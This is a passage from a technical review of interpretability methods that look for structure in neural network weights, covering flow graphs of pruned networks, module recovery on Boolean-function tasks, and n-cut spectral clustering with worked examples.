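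One reader of the original article suggested that patterns of this kind arise because the makers of MNIST shifted each digit to put its centre of mass in the middle of the image. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so the shift moves it down, and its foot reaches further from the centre than the foot of a 1. Two units in the second network respond to pixels near the bottom edge and count against a 1, which is how the network tells a 1 from a 7. The shift would also explain the blank rows above a 7. According to this reader, the network mostly identifies a digit by ruling out the others, and hardly needs to distinguish straight lines from curves.

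This claim about what the network computes goes beyond the list of weights. If it is right, moving a 7 up by a few rows without changing its shape should lower its score for 7. The same reader points out that if the digits were centred by their outlines instead, the network would have to learn a very different strategy.

*What is interpretability*, a companion article, calls for tests of this sort. It argues that an interpretability method should help people do something, such as predict a model's behaviour in a new situation or find its errors, and that a feeling of understanding is not enough. One test it proposes is whether people who have studied a model can construct inputs that produce a particular behaviour without access to the model. Böhm and colleagues judged by eye that the second set of graphs was easier to read. This is reasonable for a first exploration, but it does not show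 whether people who study those graphs would predict the network's answers better than people who study the first set.

### Shared weights and larger networks

The method failed on a convolutional network, a type long used for images. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. The network had three such layers, each with six channels (sets of outputs, one for each pattern the layer detects) and 3 × 3 filters, followed by a fully connected layer that produced the scores. Pruning reduced the convolutional layers to 6, 23 and 23 weights and the last layer from 29,040 weights to 135. Although only 187 weights remained and accuracy had fallen to 80%, the largest graph, for the score of digit 7, had 1,659 vertices, compared with 963 in the graph for all ten scores of the 539-weight classifier.

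Each weight in the fully connected classifier takes part in one multiplication per image. A weight in the first convolutional layer takes part in 26 × 26 = 676, because a 3 × 3 filter fits into a 28 × 28 image at that many positions. That layer's six remaining weights can therefore produce 4,056 multiplications. The graph for one score includes only the multiplications that lead to it, but there are still many. If the surviving weights are spread evenly over the channels, each value in the third layer draws on about 4 values in the second, and these draw on about 15 in the first. A single weight in the last layer then adds about 33 earlier multiplications to the graph, or fewer if some of its routes overlap with other weights' routes.

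Sharing also means that deleting one weight removes hundreds of edges, so pruning simplifies the graph. But the number of weights is a poor guide to the size of the remaining graph. The same is true of transformers, which apply their weight matrices at every position in a text.

Shah's main argument for the method is that it "visualizes exactly what the neural net is doing" and doesn't invent a plausible explanation or leave out details that might matter. This is true of the full flow graph, except that its numbers are rounded to two decimal places. The more readable versions are less complete, because the separate graphs for each score don't show which units they share. Even the full graph describes only the pruned network, which makes more mistakes than the original.

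Shah also thought that the graphs would become complicated very quickly and that the method would not scale to larger models, because it discards nothing. For example, the pruned LeNet-300-100 is tiny by current standards, but drawing its roughly 22,000 remaining parameters at two edges per weight would take about 44,000 edges.

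## Logic functions whose structure is known in advance

Böhm and colleagues had nothing to check their flow graphs against, because nobody knows the correct wiring of a digit classifier. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, avoided this problem by building tasks out of logic gates. They knew in advance which inputs each output used and which intermediate results the outputs shared, so they could compare a trained network's wiring with the task's.

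### Tasks built from gates

A Boolean function takes a list of bits and returns another list of bits. Patil and colleagues draw each function as a graph. Each gate node computes AND, OR or identity (a plain copy) of its inputs, and each arrow passes a bit on unchanged or negated. A sub-function is a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the graph.

Two sub-functions are input-separable if they take their inputs from non-overlapping sets of nodes. For example, if one output is x₁ AND x₂ and another is x₃ OR x₄, the two gates are input-separable. A sub-function is reused if it has two or more outgoing arrows. If a third output is NOT (x₁ AND x₂), the AND gate is reused because it supplies both the first and third outputs.

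The networks learned each function from its complete truth table, which lists the right output for every possible input. The table for a four-bit function has only 16 rows, so an experimenter can check every case. Patil and colleagues added a little random noise to the rows during training to get more examples, but they measured accuracy on the rows without noise.

### Two separate halves

The first test used a function with four inputs and four outputs. Outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 depend only on inputs 3 and 4. An unpruned network has paths from every input to every output, so Patil and colleagues tested whether the unnecessary paths were weaker on average. They measured path strength with the connectivity matrix C, whose entries are sums of path products. They used a significance test to compare the four entries from inputs 1 and 2 to outputs 3 and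 4 with the four from the same inputs to outputs 1 and 2. They then did the same for inputs 3 and 4.

They trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 units, all of which computed the function perfectly. The unnecessary paths were significantly weaker at every width in networks with one hidden layer, but at no width in networks with two or three. The weights of these deeper networks give no grounds for saying that input 1 matters more to output 1 than to output 3, even though the correct value of output 3 does not depend on input 1 at all.

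One possible reason is that C does not account for signs or inactive units, so strong paths may cancel out or carry no signal. The networks may also have kept some real dependence. An output counts as correct if it falls on the right side of a cut-off, so input 1 could slightly change the number behind output 3 without changing the answer. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

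Leftover weights can also combine in more ways in a deeper network. At a width of 24, each input reaches each output through 24 paths with one hidden layer, 576 with two and 13,824 with three. Ordinary training does little to remove the useless paths. The penalty on the squares of these networks' weights shrinks the weights without making them exactly zero.

With only four entries on each side, the significance test could easily miss a moderate difference, so the two kinds of path may still have differed in strength. But the nonsignificant result shows that a reader could not reliably tell them apart, even in a tiny network with a perfect score.

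After pruning, the unnecessary paths were significantly weaker in deeper networks too. Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained, much as Han and colleagues had, until the network could no longer match its original accuracy. They then went back to the last network that could, halved the share of edges removed at each step, and continued until a step would have removed less than one edge.

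### A shared intermediate result

The second test used a function with four inputs and 16 outputs. All four inputs feed three gates, these three feed two more, and each of those two supplies eight outputs. Every path from an input to an output therefore passes through one of the first three gates and then one of the next two.

To see whether a network shares results in the same way, Patil and colleagues added up the strengths of all paths from each hidden unit to the outputs. For each layer, they counted the fewest units that together accounted for 90% of the total. A network wired like the function would need three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second.

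| Network | First hidden layer (3 expected) | Second hidden layer (2 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | Close to the full width | Close to the full width |
| Edges pruned | Far fewer, but not the 3 shared units | 2 in most trials |
| Units pruned, then edges | Resembles the function | Resembles the function |

The unpruned networks used more units than they needed, since a network with hidden layers of only three and two units also learned the function well. When more units were available, training spread the computation across nearly all of them, so wider networks used more units.

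Edge pruning found the two gates in the second layer but not the three in the first. The difference is that those three are densely connected, since each reads all four inputs. Patil and colleagues suspect that the early rounds of edge pruning remove some edges from every unit, leaving none with enough connections to act as such a gate. Edge pruning also has no objective that favours using few units. Three units, each with four incoming edges and two outgoing, have 18 edges in total, and so do six units, each with two incoming edges and one outgoing. If both arrangements could compute the same function, a procedure that counts only edges would rate them equally.

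Patil and colleagues therefore pruned whole units first. They scored each unit by

S = |(∂L/∂a) × a|,

where a is the unit's activation and ∂L/∂a is the slope of the loss with respect to it. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same on the way. They removed the units with the lowest scores, retrained, and repeated this in ever smaller steps, as they had with edges. The remaining units still had all their connections to one another, so they could learn the densely connected gates. Only then did edge pruning remove the connections that these units did not need.

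Pruning units alone would not have been enough, because it leaves a smaller dense network.

### From wiring to modules

The two tests check for a structure that the experimenter already has in mind. Patil and colleagues find modules without this prior knowledge by grouping the units within each layer and then joining the groups across layers. Methods that learn a mask over the weights for each sub-task, by contrast, need a list of the sub-tasks.

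A pruned network might have four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Inputs 1 and 2 each feed hidden units 1 and 2, which each feed outputs 1 and 2. The other half of the network connects inputs, hidden units and outputs 3 and 4 in the same way.

Each unit gets a list with one entry for every unit in all later layers. An entry is 1 if at least one path leads from the unit to that later unit, and 0 otherwise. With hidden units listed before outputs, inputs 1 and 2 both have the list (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and inputs 3 and 4 both have (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The idea is that units working on the same sub-function feed into the same later units.

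The procedure then measures how different these lists are by their cosine distance. For two units that reach oᵢ and oⱼ later units and have oᵢⱼ of them in common, this distance is

1 − oᵢⱼ / √(oᵢ × oⱼ).

The distance between inputs 1 and 2 is 0 because their lists are identical, and the distance between inputs 1 and 3 is 1 because their lists share no entries. Agglomerative clustering starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. This gives one possible grouping for each number of groups.

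To choose among them, Patil and colleagues adapt a standard modularity score. They divide all the distances by their total, so that they add up to 1, and write Aᵢⱼ for the sum of the distances between members of group i and members of group j. The score is

M = Σᵢ (Aᵢᵢ − (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ)²).

The first term is the distance inside each group, and the second is the distance expected there by chance. A lower score is better because members of a good group are close together. In the example, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} have no distance inside them and each accounts for half the total, so M = 2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5. Putting inputs 3 and 4 in separate groups raises M to −0.375. Pairing input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4 gives 0, which is no better than chance.

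The score M cannot distinguish units that all belong together from units that each stand alone. M is always 0 for a single group and never above 0 when every unit is on its own, so the score tends to favour splitting even when the units belong together. The procedure therefore also runs a separability test whenever the best grouping has two groups, or one fewer than the number of units, or a score close to zero. This test compares the number of later units that two units share with the number expected by chance, g × (oᵢ/g) × (oⱼ/g), where g is the number of later units. The two units count as separable if they share fewer than expected.

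In the example, the best grouping has two groups, so the test applies. Each group reaches four of the eight later units, which gives an expected overlap of 8 × ½ × ½ = 2. The two groups share no later units, so they are separable. Inputs 1 and 2 share four, more than the expected two, so there is no reason to split them, and the answer remains two groups.

Finally, the procedure merges two groups from neighbouring layers if at least 90% of the edges leaving the first group go to the second and at least 90% of the edges entering the second come from the first. An output joins a module if at least 90% of the output's incoming edges come from that module. In the example, all these fractions are 100%, and the procedure produces two modules that run from the inputs to the outputs.

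The lists record only whether a path exists, so the method relies on pruning to remove useless edges. One stray edge from input 1 to hidden unit 3, however small its weight, adds hidden unit 3 and outputs 3 and 4 to the list for input 1. Input 1's distance from input 2 then rises from 0 to 0.24, and its distance from input 3 falls from 1 to 0.43. Clustering would still pair inputs 1 and 2, but a few more such edges could change that.

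### How often the procedure succeeds

Patil and colleagues tested the whole procedure on four functions. One had input-separable sub-functions, one had a reused sub-function, one had sub-functions of both kinds, and one was so densely connected that the right answer was a single module. They ran 36 trials per function, covering three widths, three depths and four random seeds. Their slides report success in 36, 35, 36 and 36 trials respectively. The last result is important because a clustering method could easily split any network into modules, even one that should stay whole.

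These rates probably overstate the procedure's performance somewhat, because it was tuned on the same four functions. In the comparison of clustering settings, for example, two ways of choosing the number of groups succeeded 99% of the time and two others succeeded 49% of the time.

Training settings also mattered, particularly for the reused sub-function. Patil and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 24 units, using four seeds. At a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.01, the procedure recovered the structure for at most one of the four seeds, whatever the batch size. Raising the rate to 0.1 let it recover the structure for all four seeds at batch sizes of 2, 4 and 8. All these networks computed the function perfectly, but training at low rates tended to leave more edges after pruning, which made the structures less efficient.

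A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that pruning has found the simplest wiring. The stopping rule does not guarantee it either, because it tries removing the smallest weights first and may leave a larger weight that the network does not need. Patil and colleagues reduced this problem by trying 70 combinations of pruning steps for each network and keeping the sparsest result. This selection does not use the known structure, but it multiplies the computation required by a method that already retrains the network after every step.

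The 36 trials for each function also test many networks on the same task. With four input bits and one output bit, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions, and with six input bits, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026), which also uses Boolean functions as tasks, covers every function and every wiring for small networks but only samples of both for larger ones. *Neural Sculpting* uses a small, deliberately chosen set of functions, so its success rates don't show how well the method would work on a typical Boolean function.

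### Where recovery fails

Patil and colleagues varied the tasks to find out what makes a structure hard to recover. One factor is how often the network can reuse a result. When they reduced the number of outputs that each of the two shared gates supplied from eight to one, the success rate fell. Building a shared gate takes edges, and if only one or two outputs use it, the network may not save any edges overall.

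Patil and colleagues also varied the overlap between inputs, using two sub-functions with four inputs each that had between zero and four inputs in common. The more inputs the sub-functions shared, the less often the procedure separated them. Early hidden units in particular tended to end up in a single module. Patil and colleagues attribute this partly to unit pruning, which favours hidden units that can serve both sub-functions. Unit pruning can therefore hide the boundary between two sub-functions, even though it reveals reused ones. When the sub-functions shared all their inputs, some networks had structures that matched none of the valid function graphs.

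The network also needs enough layers. One function had five levels, counting inputs and outputs, in which two input-separable sub-functions fed an intermediate one, which supplied two output sub-functions. Networks with at least five layers could recover all three kinds of sub-function. Shallower ones recovered the input-separable pair but merged everything after it into one module. A network with fewer layers has to compute the function in fewer steps, so this merging is not exactly an error. But it means that a single large module may reflect either the task itself or a network that is too shallow.

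### Two tasks with handwritten digits

Patil and colleagues also tested the method on two tasks with MNIST images. In the simpler one, the network receives two images side by side and must classify both, with ten outputs for each. Neither image helps classify the other, so the correct structure is two separate networks. The method found two completely separate modules in 31 of 36 trials according to the main text, or 33 according to an appendix.

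This test is much larger than those on the logic functions, with 1,568 input pixels and hidden layers of up to 1,568 units. In a successful trial, no pixel of one image can affect the classification of the other. Each digit has its own ten scores, so picking the highest score does not bring the dependence back, unlike in the classifier of Böhm and colleagues.

In the harder task, both digits lie between 0 and 7, and the outputs are three Boolean functions of the digits written as three-bit numbers. The expected structure has two modules that recognise the digits, followed by three that compute the functions. The procedure usually found the three output modules. It found the two input modules only in deeper networks, and it rarely divided the middle layers correctly at any depth. One or two of these layers usually formed a single module, separate from the input and output modules.

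Patil and colleagues suggest that even the deepest networks may have had too few layers. Or the networks may have solved the task differently. Their training targets were the outputs of the three functions, so they did not have to represent each digit as three bits. Since nobody knows what the middle layers were computing, the result does not show whether the clustering missed two modules or there was only one.

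The stopping rule is also looser for images. Patil and colleagues pruned as long as accuracy stayed at least 99% on the simpler task and 98% on the harder one. Pruning had to preserve every answer in a truth table, but with a 98% threshold it can remove a route that matters for one image pair in a hundred. They also relaxed the clustering, requiring 60% of the edges between two groups for a merger instead of 90%. Someone with an unfamiliar task would have to choose these thresholds without knowing the right answer.

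### Several correct decompositions

In many of the trials that Patil and colleagues counted as failures, pruning had produced a different but correct structure. The function with five levels, for example, can also be built from other graphs, with two, four or six extra edges. Pruned networks often matched one of these instead of the original.

When each output sub-function was used only once, several graphs with the same number of nodes and edges represented the same function, and different networks matched different graphs, even at the same depth. Extra edges might suggest that pruning had stopped too early, but these graphs differed without having extra edges.

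A network can compute x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ by combining x₁ with x₂ first and then bringing in x₃, or by starting with x₂ and x₃. Both versions use two gates with two inputs each and give the same output for all eight inputs. An analyst would report that x₁ and x₂ form a sub-function in the first network, and that x₂ and x₃ form one in the second. Both reports would describe their networks correctly, but neither would show how the task itself is structured.

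Dependence does not have this ambiguity, because the truth table determines which inputs each output depends on. Every network that computes the function exactly must therefore have the same dependences for Boolean inputs. In the first test, outputs 3 and 4 do not depend on inputs 1 and 2, whichever gates connect the rest. Only the intermediate steps can differ between networks. Separation between whole groups of inputs and outputs is therefore the best evidence about the task itself that *Neural Sculpting* recovers, while a reused intermediate result may reflect only how one network solved the task.

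As with the cart-pole controller, the pruned network may not work like the original, because retraining after each pruning step can change how it computes its answers. Georgia Tech's *Ph.D. Dissertation Defense* (2024), a summary of Patil's thesis, describes the procedure as "guiding" networks to reflect the structure of the task.

### Work since 2023

In later research, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), from the same group, built known structure into networks before training instead of looking for it afterwards. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization* reports that reusing modules made learning more efficient, improved results on new data, and allowed modular networks to excel when data were scarce. These benefits depend on the designer knowing the right structure beforehand.

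In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) looked for parts in trained networks by ablation instead of wiring. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned five rules for two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule had its own block of outputs. Instead of pruning, they penalized the absolute values of the weights, which can push weights to zero during training.

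They then set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the quarter of weights in each layer with the largest effect on its output and removed the rest. The reduced network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with five Boolean-style rules and with arithmetic on pairs of MNIST digits.

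Without the penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved their rule, whereas with a strong penalty, far fewer weights were enough to keep accuracy close to that of the full network. A penalty on squared weights, the kind that Patil and colleagues used in training, gave larger and less accurate parts. This fits their finding that unpruned networks did not show two separate halves, although the tasks and measurements differ.

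Shi and colleagues also scored how concentrated the weights' influence was on single rules. In the deepest hidden block, the median score at the end of training was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong one, while the first block stayed much less specialised. Some sharing near the inputs is expected, because although a² and b² are input-separable in the terms of *Neural Sculpting*, the other three rules depend on both numbers. This sharing also resembles the merging of early layers when sub-functions had overlapping inputs.

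This method requires knowing in advance which outputs belong to which rule, so it cannot discover unknown sub-functions, as *Neural Sculpting* tries to. But it gives more direct evidence of what the parts do. Shi and colleagues connected extracted parts along a different route and reproduced a composite rule that the network had learned, without retraining or changing any of the weights they kept.

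## Clustering the weights of image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers, unlike the logic functions of Patil and colleagues, have no known modules to check a method against. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues therefore test whether a trained network divides into groups more cleanly than copies of it with shuffled weights. They had tried this approach on a smaller range of networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

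### From weights to a graph

The method first represents the network as an undirected graph. In a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers, such as LeNet-300-100), the vertices include the input pixels and the output scores, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the corresponding network weight.

Convolutional networks need a different graph because they use the same filters all over the image. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, makes each channel a vertex. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them, so a 3 × 3 filter contributes nine numbers to one edge. The graph leaves out the input, the output and any fully connected layers, so its clusters contain no pixels or classes and cannot show which parts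 of an image affect which answers.

Like the connectivity matrix, the graph ignores signs and biases, so the edges of a unit that never activates count as much as any others.

### Scoring a division

Filan and colleagues score each division with the normalized cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to X_k, it is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ), the group's volume, adds up the edge weights at each of its vertices. An edge inside the group counts twice in the volume, once at each end, and an edge that leaves the group counts once. Some definitions halve the sum, so scores from different papers can differ by a factor of 2.

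Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The edges x₁–h₁, h₁–y₁, x₂–h₂ and h₂–y₂ have weight 1, and x₁–h₂ has weight 0.1. The obvious division puts everything with subscript 1 in one group and everything with subscript 2 in the other. Each group has two inner edges of weight 1 and one outgoing edge of weight 0.1, which gives it a volume of 2 × 2 + 0.1 = 4.1. The score is

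n-cut = 0.1/4.1 + 0.1/4.1 ≈ 0.049.

Each term is the probability that a random walker leaves a group in one step. The walker starts at a vertex in the group, chosen in proportion to its total edge weight, and follows one of that vertex's edges, again chosen in proportion to weight. In the example, the walker leaves the group 2.4% of the time. The n-cut is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups.

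Dividing by the volume stops the method from splitting off a single weakly connected unit. Cutting off y₁ would remove only one edge, but all of y₁'s weight lies on that edge, so its term would be 1, the largest possible value.

If the groups are completely disconnected, the n-cut is 0. If all weights are equal and each of k groups contains the same share of every layer, a fraction (k − 1)/k of each group's weight connects it to other groups, so the n-cut is k − 1, or 3 for four groups.

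A low n-cut doesn't necessarily mean that the network contains separate streams running from input to output. Consider a fully connected network with five weight matrices, all with the same total absolute weight. Dividing it side by side into two equal halves gives an n-cut of about 1 if the weights are uniform. Separating the early layers from the late ones cuts only the middle matrix. Each group has a volume of five matrices' worth of weight (two inner matrices counted twice and the cut one counted once), so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The split between early and late layers therefore scores better, even though any deep network can be split this way. Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer before examining what its units do, since layers at different depths tend to represent different things.

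### Finding a division

Even 100 units can be divided into two groups in more than 10²⁹ ways, so a computer cannot try them all. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division approximately:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, with a row and a column for each vertex, and put the total edge weight at each vertex on the diagonal of a second matrix D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix.
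3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per vertex, that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Describe each vertex by its k numbers, one from each eigenvector, and treat these as coordinates.
5. Group the resulting points with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each point with the group whose average is nearest.

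Multiplying a list of numbers by L gives, for each vertex, its own number minus the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. If the eigenvalue is small, these differences are small, so strongly connected vertices must have similar numbers.

In the six-unit example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value at every unit, so it cannot divide them. The next eigenvalue is about 0.045. Its eigenvector has the values 0.90, 1.05 and 1.10 at x₁, h₁ and y₁, and −1.05, −1.00 and −1.05 at x₂, h₂ and y₂. K-means with two groups then recovers the division by subscript. The value at x₁ is the closest to zero in its group because x₁ is the unit with an edge to the other group.

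The analyst has to choose k. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* used four clusters, while Hod and colleagues used 16 for smaller networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The algorithm returns k groups even when the network has no natural division or has a different number of parts. It may also miss the best division for a given k, so a high n-cut could result from a poor search.

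### Comparing a network with its shuffles

An n-cut is hard to interpret on its own, because sparse graphs are easier to cut than dense ones. In an extreme case, each unit connects to exactly one unit in the next layer. With 100 units per layer, such a network consists of 100 separate chains, so it can be divided into four groups with an n-cut of 0, even if the connections were picked at random.

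Filan and colleagues make 50 copies of each network and randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps the number of zeros in each layer the same. They cluster each copy in the same way as the original and see where the original's n-cut falls among those of the copies. A network is clusterable in the absolute sense if its n-cut is low, and in the relative sense if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

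A network's n-cut and how it compares with the n-cuts of its shuffles can disagree in either direction. Pruning may reduce the n-cut of a network and of its shuffles by the same amount, making the network easier to divide but no easier than expected by chance. Conversely, a network may have a slightly lower n-cut than all of its shuffles while most of its weight still runs between clusters. Its weights are not randomly placed, but an analyst who studied one cluster alone would miss most of what goes into it.

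A network no different from its shuffles would have the lowest n-cut of all 51 about 2% of the time. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* used 320 shuffles, which reduces this to about 0.3%. More shuffles make it less likely that a low rank is luck, but they don't widen the gap between the network's n-cut and those of its shuffles. The size of that gap matters as well as the rank, because random differences between shuffles tend to average out in large networks, so even a tiny gap can put the real network below all of them.

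Even when a network clusters better than its shuffled versions, the comparison also doesn't show what kind of structure it has. Training on handwritten digits concentrates weights on the middle of the image, as in the LeNet-300-100 that Han and colleagues pruned, and shuffling spreads them out. The shuffled networks therefore differ from the original in how much weight each pixel has, as well as in how the units group together. A stricter baseline would keep each unit's total weight roughly the same and change only which units it connects to.

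The 2020 paper also uses shuffles that preserve the network's topology, meaning which connections exist, and rearrange only the sizes of the surviving weights. If a network clusters better than its ordinary shuffles but not better than these, its clusters come from the pattern of surviving connections. If it clusters better than both, the sizes of the weights contribute too.

### Perceptrons, convolutional networks and larger models

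The clearest results come from multilayer perceptrons trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small images of clothing. Filan and colleagues pruned these networks until 90% of the weights were zero. Pruning made the networks more clusterable relative to their shuffles, and the surviving weights were more grouped than expected from their number and sizes alone.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step, strengthened the effect considerably in the 2020 experiments. This is a little surprising, because a network trained with dropout cannot rely on any single unit, and one might therefore expect it to spread information over many units and connect them more evenly. Networks trained on the same images with and without dropout differed, so clustering depends on the training method as well as the data.

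Relative clusterability also depends on the training data. In the 2020 paper, multilayer perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were less clusterable than their shuffles. Pruning therefore doesn't produce relative clusterability in every multilayer perceptron, so an analyst has to test for it.

Even the networks that were more modular than their shuffled versions were far from splitting into separate pieces. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* describes them as still rather monolithic in absolute terms. The "surprisingly" in the title refers to the comparison with chance. The absolute score matters more to someone who hopes to study one part of a network without the rest, because it measures how much of a cluster's connection weight leads outside the cluster.

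In small convolutional networks, pruning did not raise relative clusterability. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which applies the same kind of measure to pruned vision transformers, summarizes the earlier work as a contrast between perceptrons and small convolutional networks. The contrast may come from how the graphs are built. An edge between two channels sums a whole grid of weights, so it disappears only when pruning has removed all of them. If pruning set 90% of the weights to zero at random, a 3 × 3 grid would lose all nine weights only 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), so about 61% of the edges would remain, compared with 10% in a multilayer perceptron.

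Filan and colleagues also examined VGG, a deeper convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, and several models trained on ImageNet, which they compared with 100 shuffles each. Across their experiments, trained networks were typically more clusterable than randomly initialized ones and often more so than their shuffles. The comparison with random initialization is the weaker test, because training changes the distribution of weights as well as their arrangement. A few large weights among many small ones can make a graph easier to cut wherever they are.

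Later work gives a more direct idea of how mixed the clusters of an ordinary network are. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, adapted the spectral method to a single layer at a time and measured

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters, C was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. About 40% of the squared weight ran between the clusters. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters highly enmeshed, and they report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model. C is not interchangeable with the n-cut, because squaring gives large weights more influence, but both scores suggest that clusters remain strongly connected to each other after ordinary training.

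None of these scores shows what a cluster does. The 2020 paper states that its method gives almost no understanding of the modules' functions, and Hod and colleagues developed separate tests for whether clusters have distinct functions.

### Two images in one input

Training might produce clusters because the task has parts. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input contains two images. The network has to process the images separately and then combine the results. A natural solution would use two streams that meet near the output, whereas the correct streams in the two-digit task of Patil and colleagues never meet.

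This makes it possible to vary the task while keeping the architecture and training method the same. If networks cluster more when the images need separate processing, the structure of the task is one cause of clustering. But it need not be the cause in an ordinary classifier. Pruned perceptrons trained on single digits already cluster better than their shuffled versions, although recognising a single digit has no comparable division into two jobs. Dropout also affects clustering without changing the task, which suggests another influence.

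The n-cut also doesn't show where the clusters are. A network trained on two images could have a low n-cut because it divides into early and late layers, with both images in the same cluster. To show that the clusters follow the task, an analyst would have to check that the pixels of the two images are in different clusters, and that this division continues through the hidden layers until the streams meet.

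The number of clusters, k, further complicates the comparison. Suppose a network consists of two completely separate halves, each with uniform connections inside. With k = 2, its n-cut is 0. With k = 4, the algorithm has to split both halves. If it splits each one side by side into two equal groups, half of each group's weight connects it to the other group in its half, and the n-cut is 4 × ½ = 2. A uniform network without any separation would score 3 when divided side by side into four equal groups. The separation still lowers the score, but someone who saw only the 2 would not guess that the network had two independent parts.

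### Training networks to cluster

If ordinary training leaves clusters too mixed to study separately, an engineer can try to encourage cleaner ones. Filan and colleagues introduced a regularizer (an extra penalty in the loss) and a special initialization to do this.

The n-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on which group each unit belongs to, and a unit switches groups all at once. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian change smoothly with the weights, and for any division into k groups, the n-cut is at least the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues. In the six-unit example, the two smallest are 0 and 0.045, and the n-cut is 0.049. Penalizing the small eigenvalues therefore reduces the lower bound on the n-cut, but does not guarantee that the n-cut will fall.

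The slope of an eigenvalue shows how such a penalty acts on individual connections. Let v be the eigenvector for the eigenvalue λ, with values vᵢ and vⱼ at the two ends of an edge. Increasing the weight of that edge changes λ at a rate proportional to

(vᵢ − vⱼ)² − λ(vᵢ² + vⱼ²).

If the edge joins two clusters, its ends have very different values, so the expression is positive and the penalty pushes the weight down. Inside a cluster, the ends of an edge have nearly equal values and the expression is usually negative, so the penalty favours a larger weight. In the example, increasing the weight of the cross-link x₁–h₂ by 0.01 raises the eigenvalue by about 0.004, while the same increase on x₁–h₁ lowers it by less than 0.0001. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the weak connection between the groups.

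The initialization encourages clusters by assigning the units to groups and making the initial weights stronger within groups than between them. Training can still strengthen the connections between groups if the task requires them, but it is less likely to do so if the network can solve the task without them. The methods that Filan and colleagues introduced made multilayer perceptrons more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

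Golechha and colleagues later used their own measure, C, for the same purpose. They fixed the groups in advance and minimised the usual loss minus a multiple of C, which favours keeping the network's squared weight inside the groups. Groups chosen from the network's gradients gave a slightly better starting point than arbitrary ones, but the advantage disappeared after training, so they used equal-sized blocks of neighbouring units. This makes sense for hidden units, because any of them can learn any role, whatever its position.

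With this loss, a one-layer transformer learned addition with remainders (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2) perfectly, and every component trained with it became completely clusterable. A high C in a network trained this way is much weaker evidence about the task than a high C in an ordinary network, because the engineer chose the groups and trained the network to keep them separate. It does show that a solution with separate groups exists.

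### The same function with a different score

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and have very different n-cuts, which is a weakness of the n-cut both as a measurement and as a training target.

In the six-unit example, multiplying h₂'s incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives the edge x₁–h₂ weight 1, x₂–h₂ weight 10 and h₂–y₂ weight 0.1. This is the kind of rescaling that Gonon and colleagues describe, so it changes neither the function nor the path products. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls it a neuron-wise rescaling symmetry.

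The division by subscript is still the best one, but its score is different:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight between the groups | 0.1 | 1 |
| Volume of group 1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Volume of group 2 | 4.1 | 21.2 |
| n-cut | 0.049 | 0.247 |

The n-cut is now five times larger, even though the two networks give the same outputs. Dividing h₂'s incoming weights in the original network by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 instead lowers the n-cut to 0.003. Shrinking the incoming weights further, and increasing the outgoing weight to match, would bring the n-cut arbitrarily close to zero without making y₂ any less sensitive to x₁.

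A penalty on the eigenvalues has the same problem if it uses the raw weights. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.045 to 0.160 in the rescaled network, so training could reduce the penalty just by rescaling units. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), the same rescaling symmetry undermined some measures of the breadth of a network's basin in the loss surface. Researchers had used these measures to study how well networks perform on new data.

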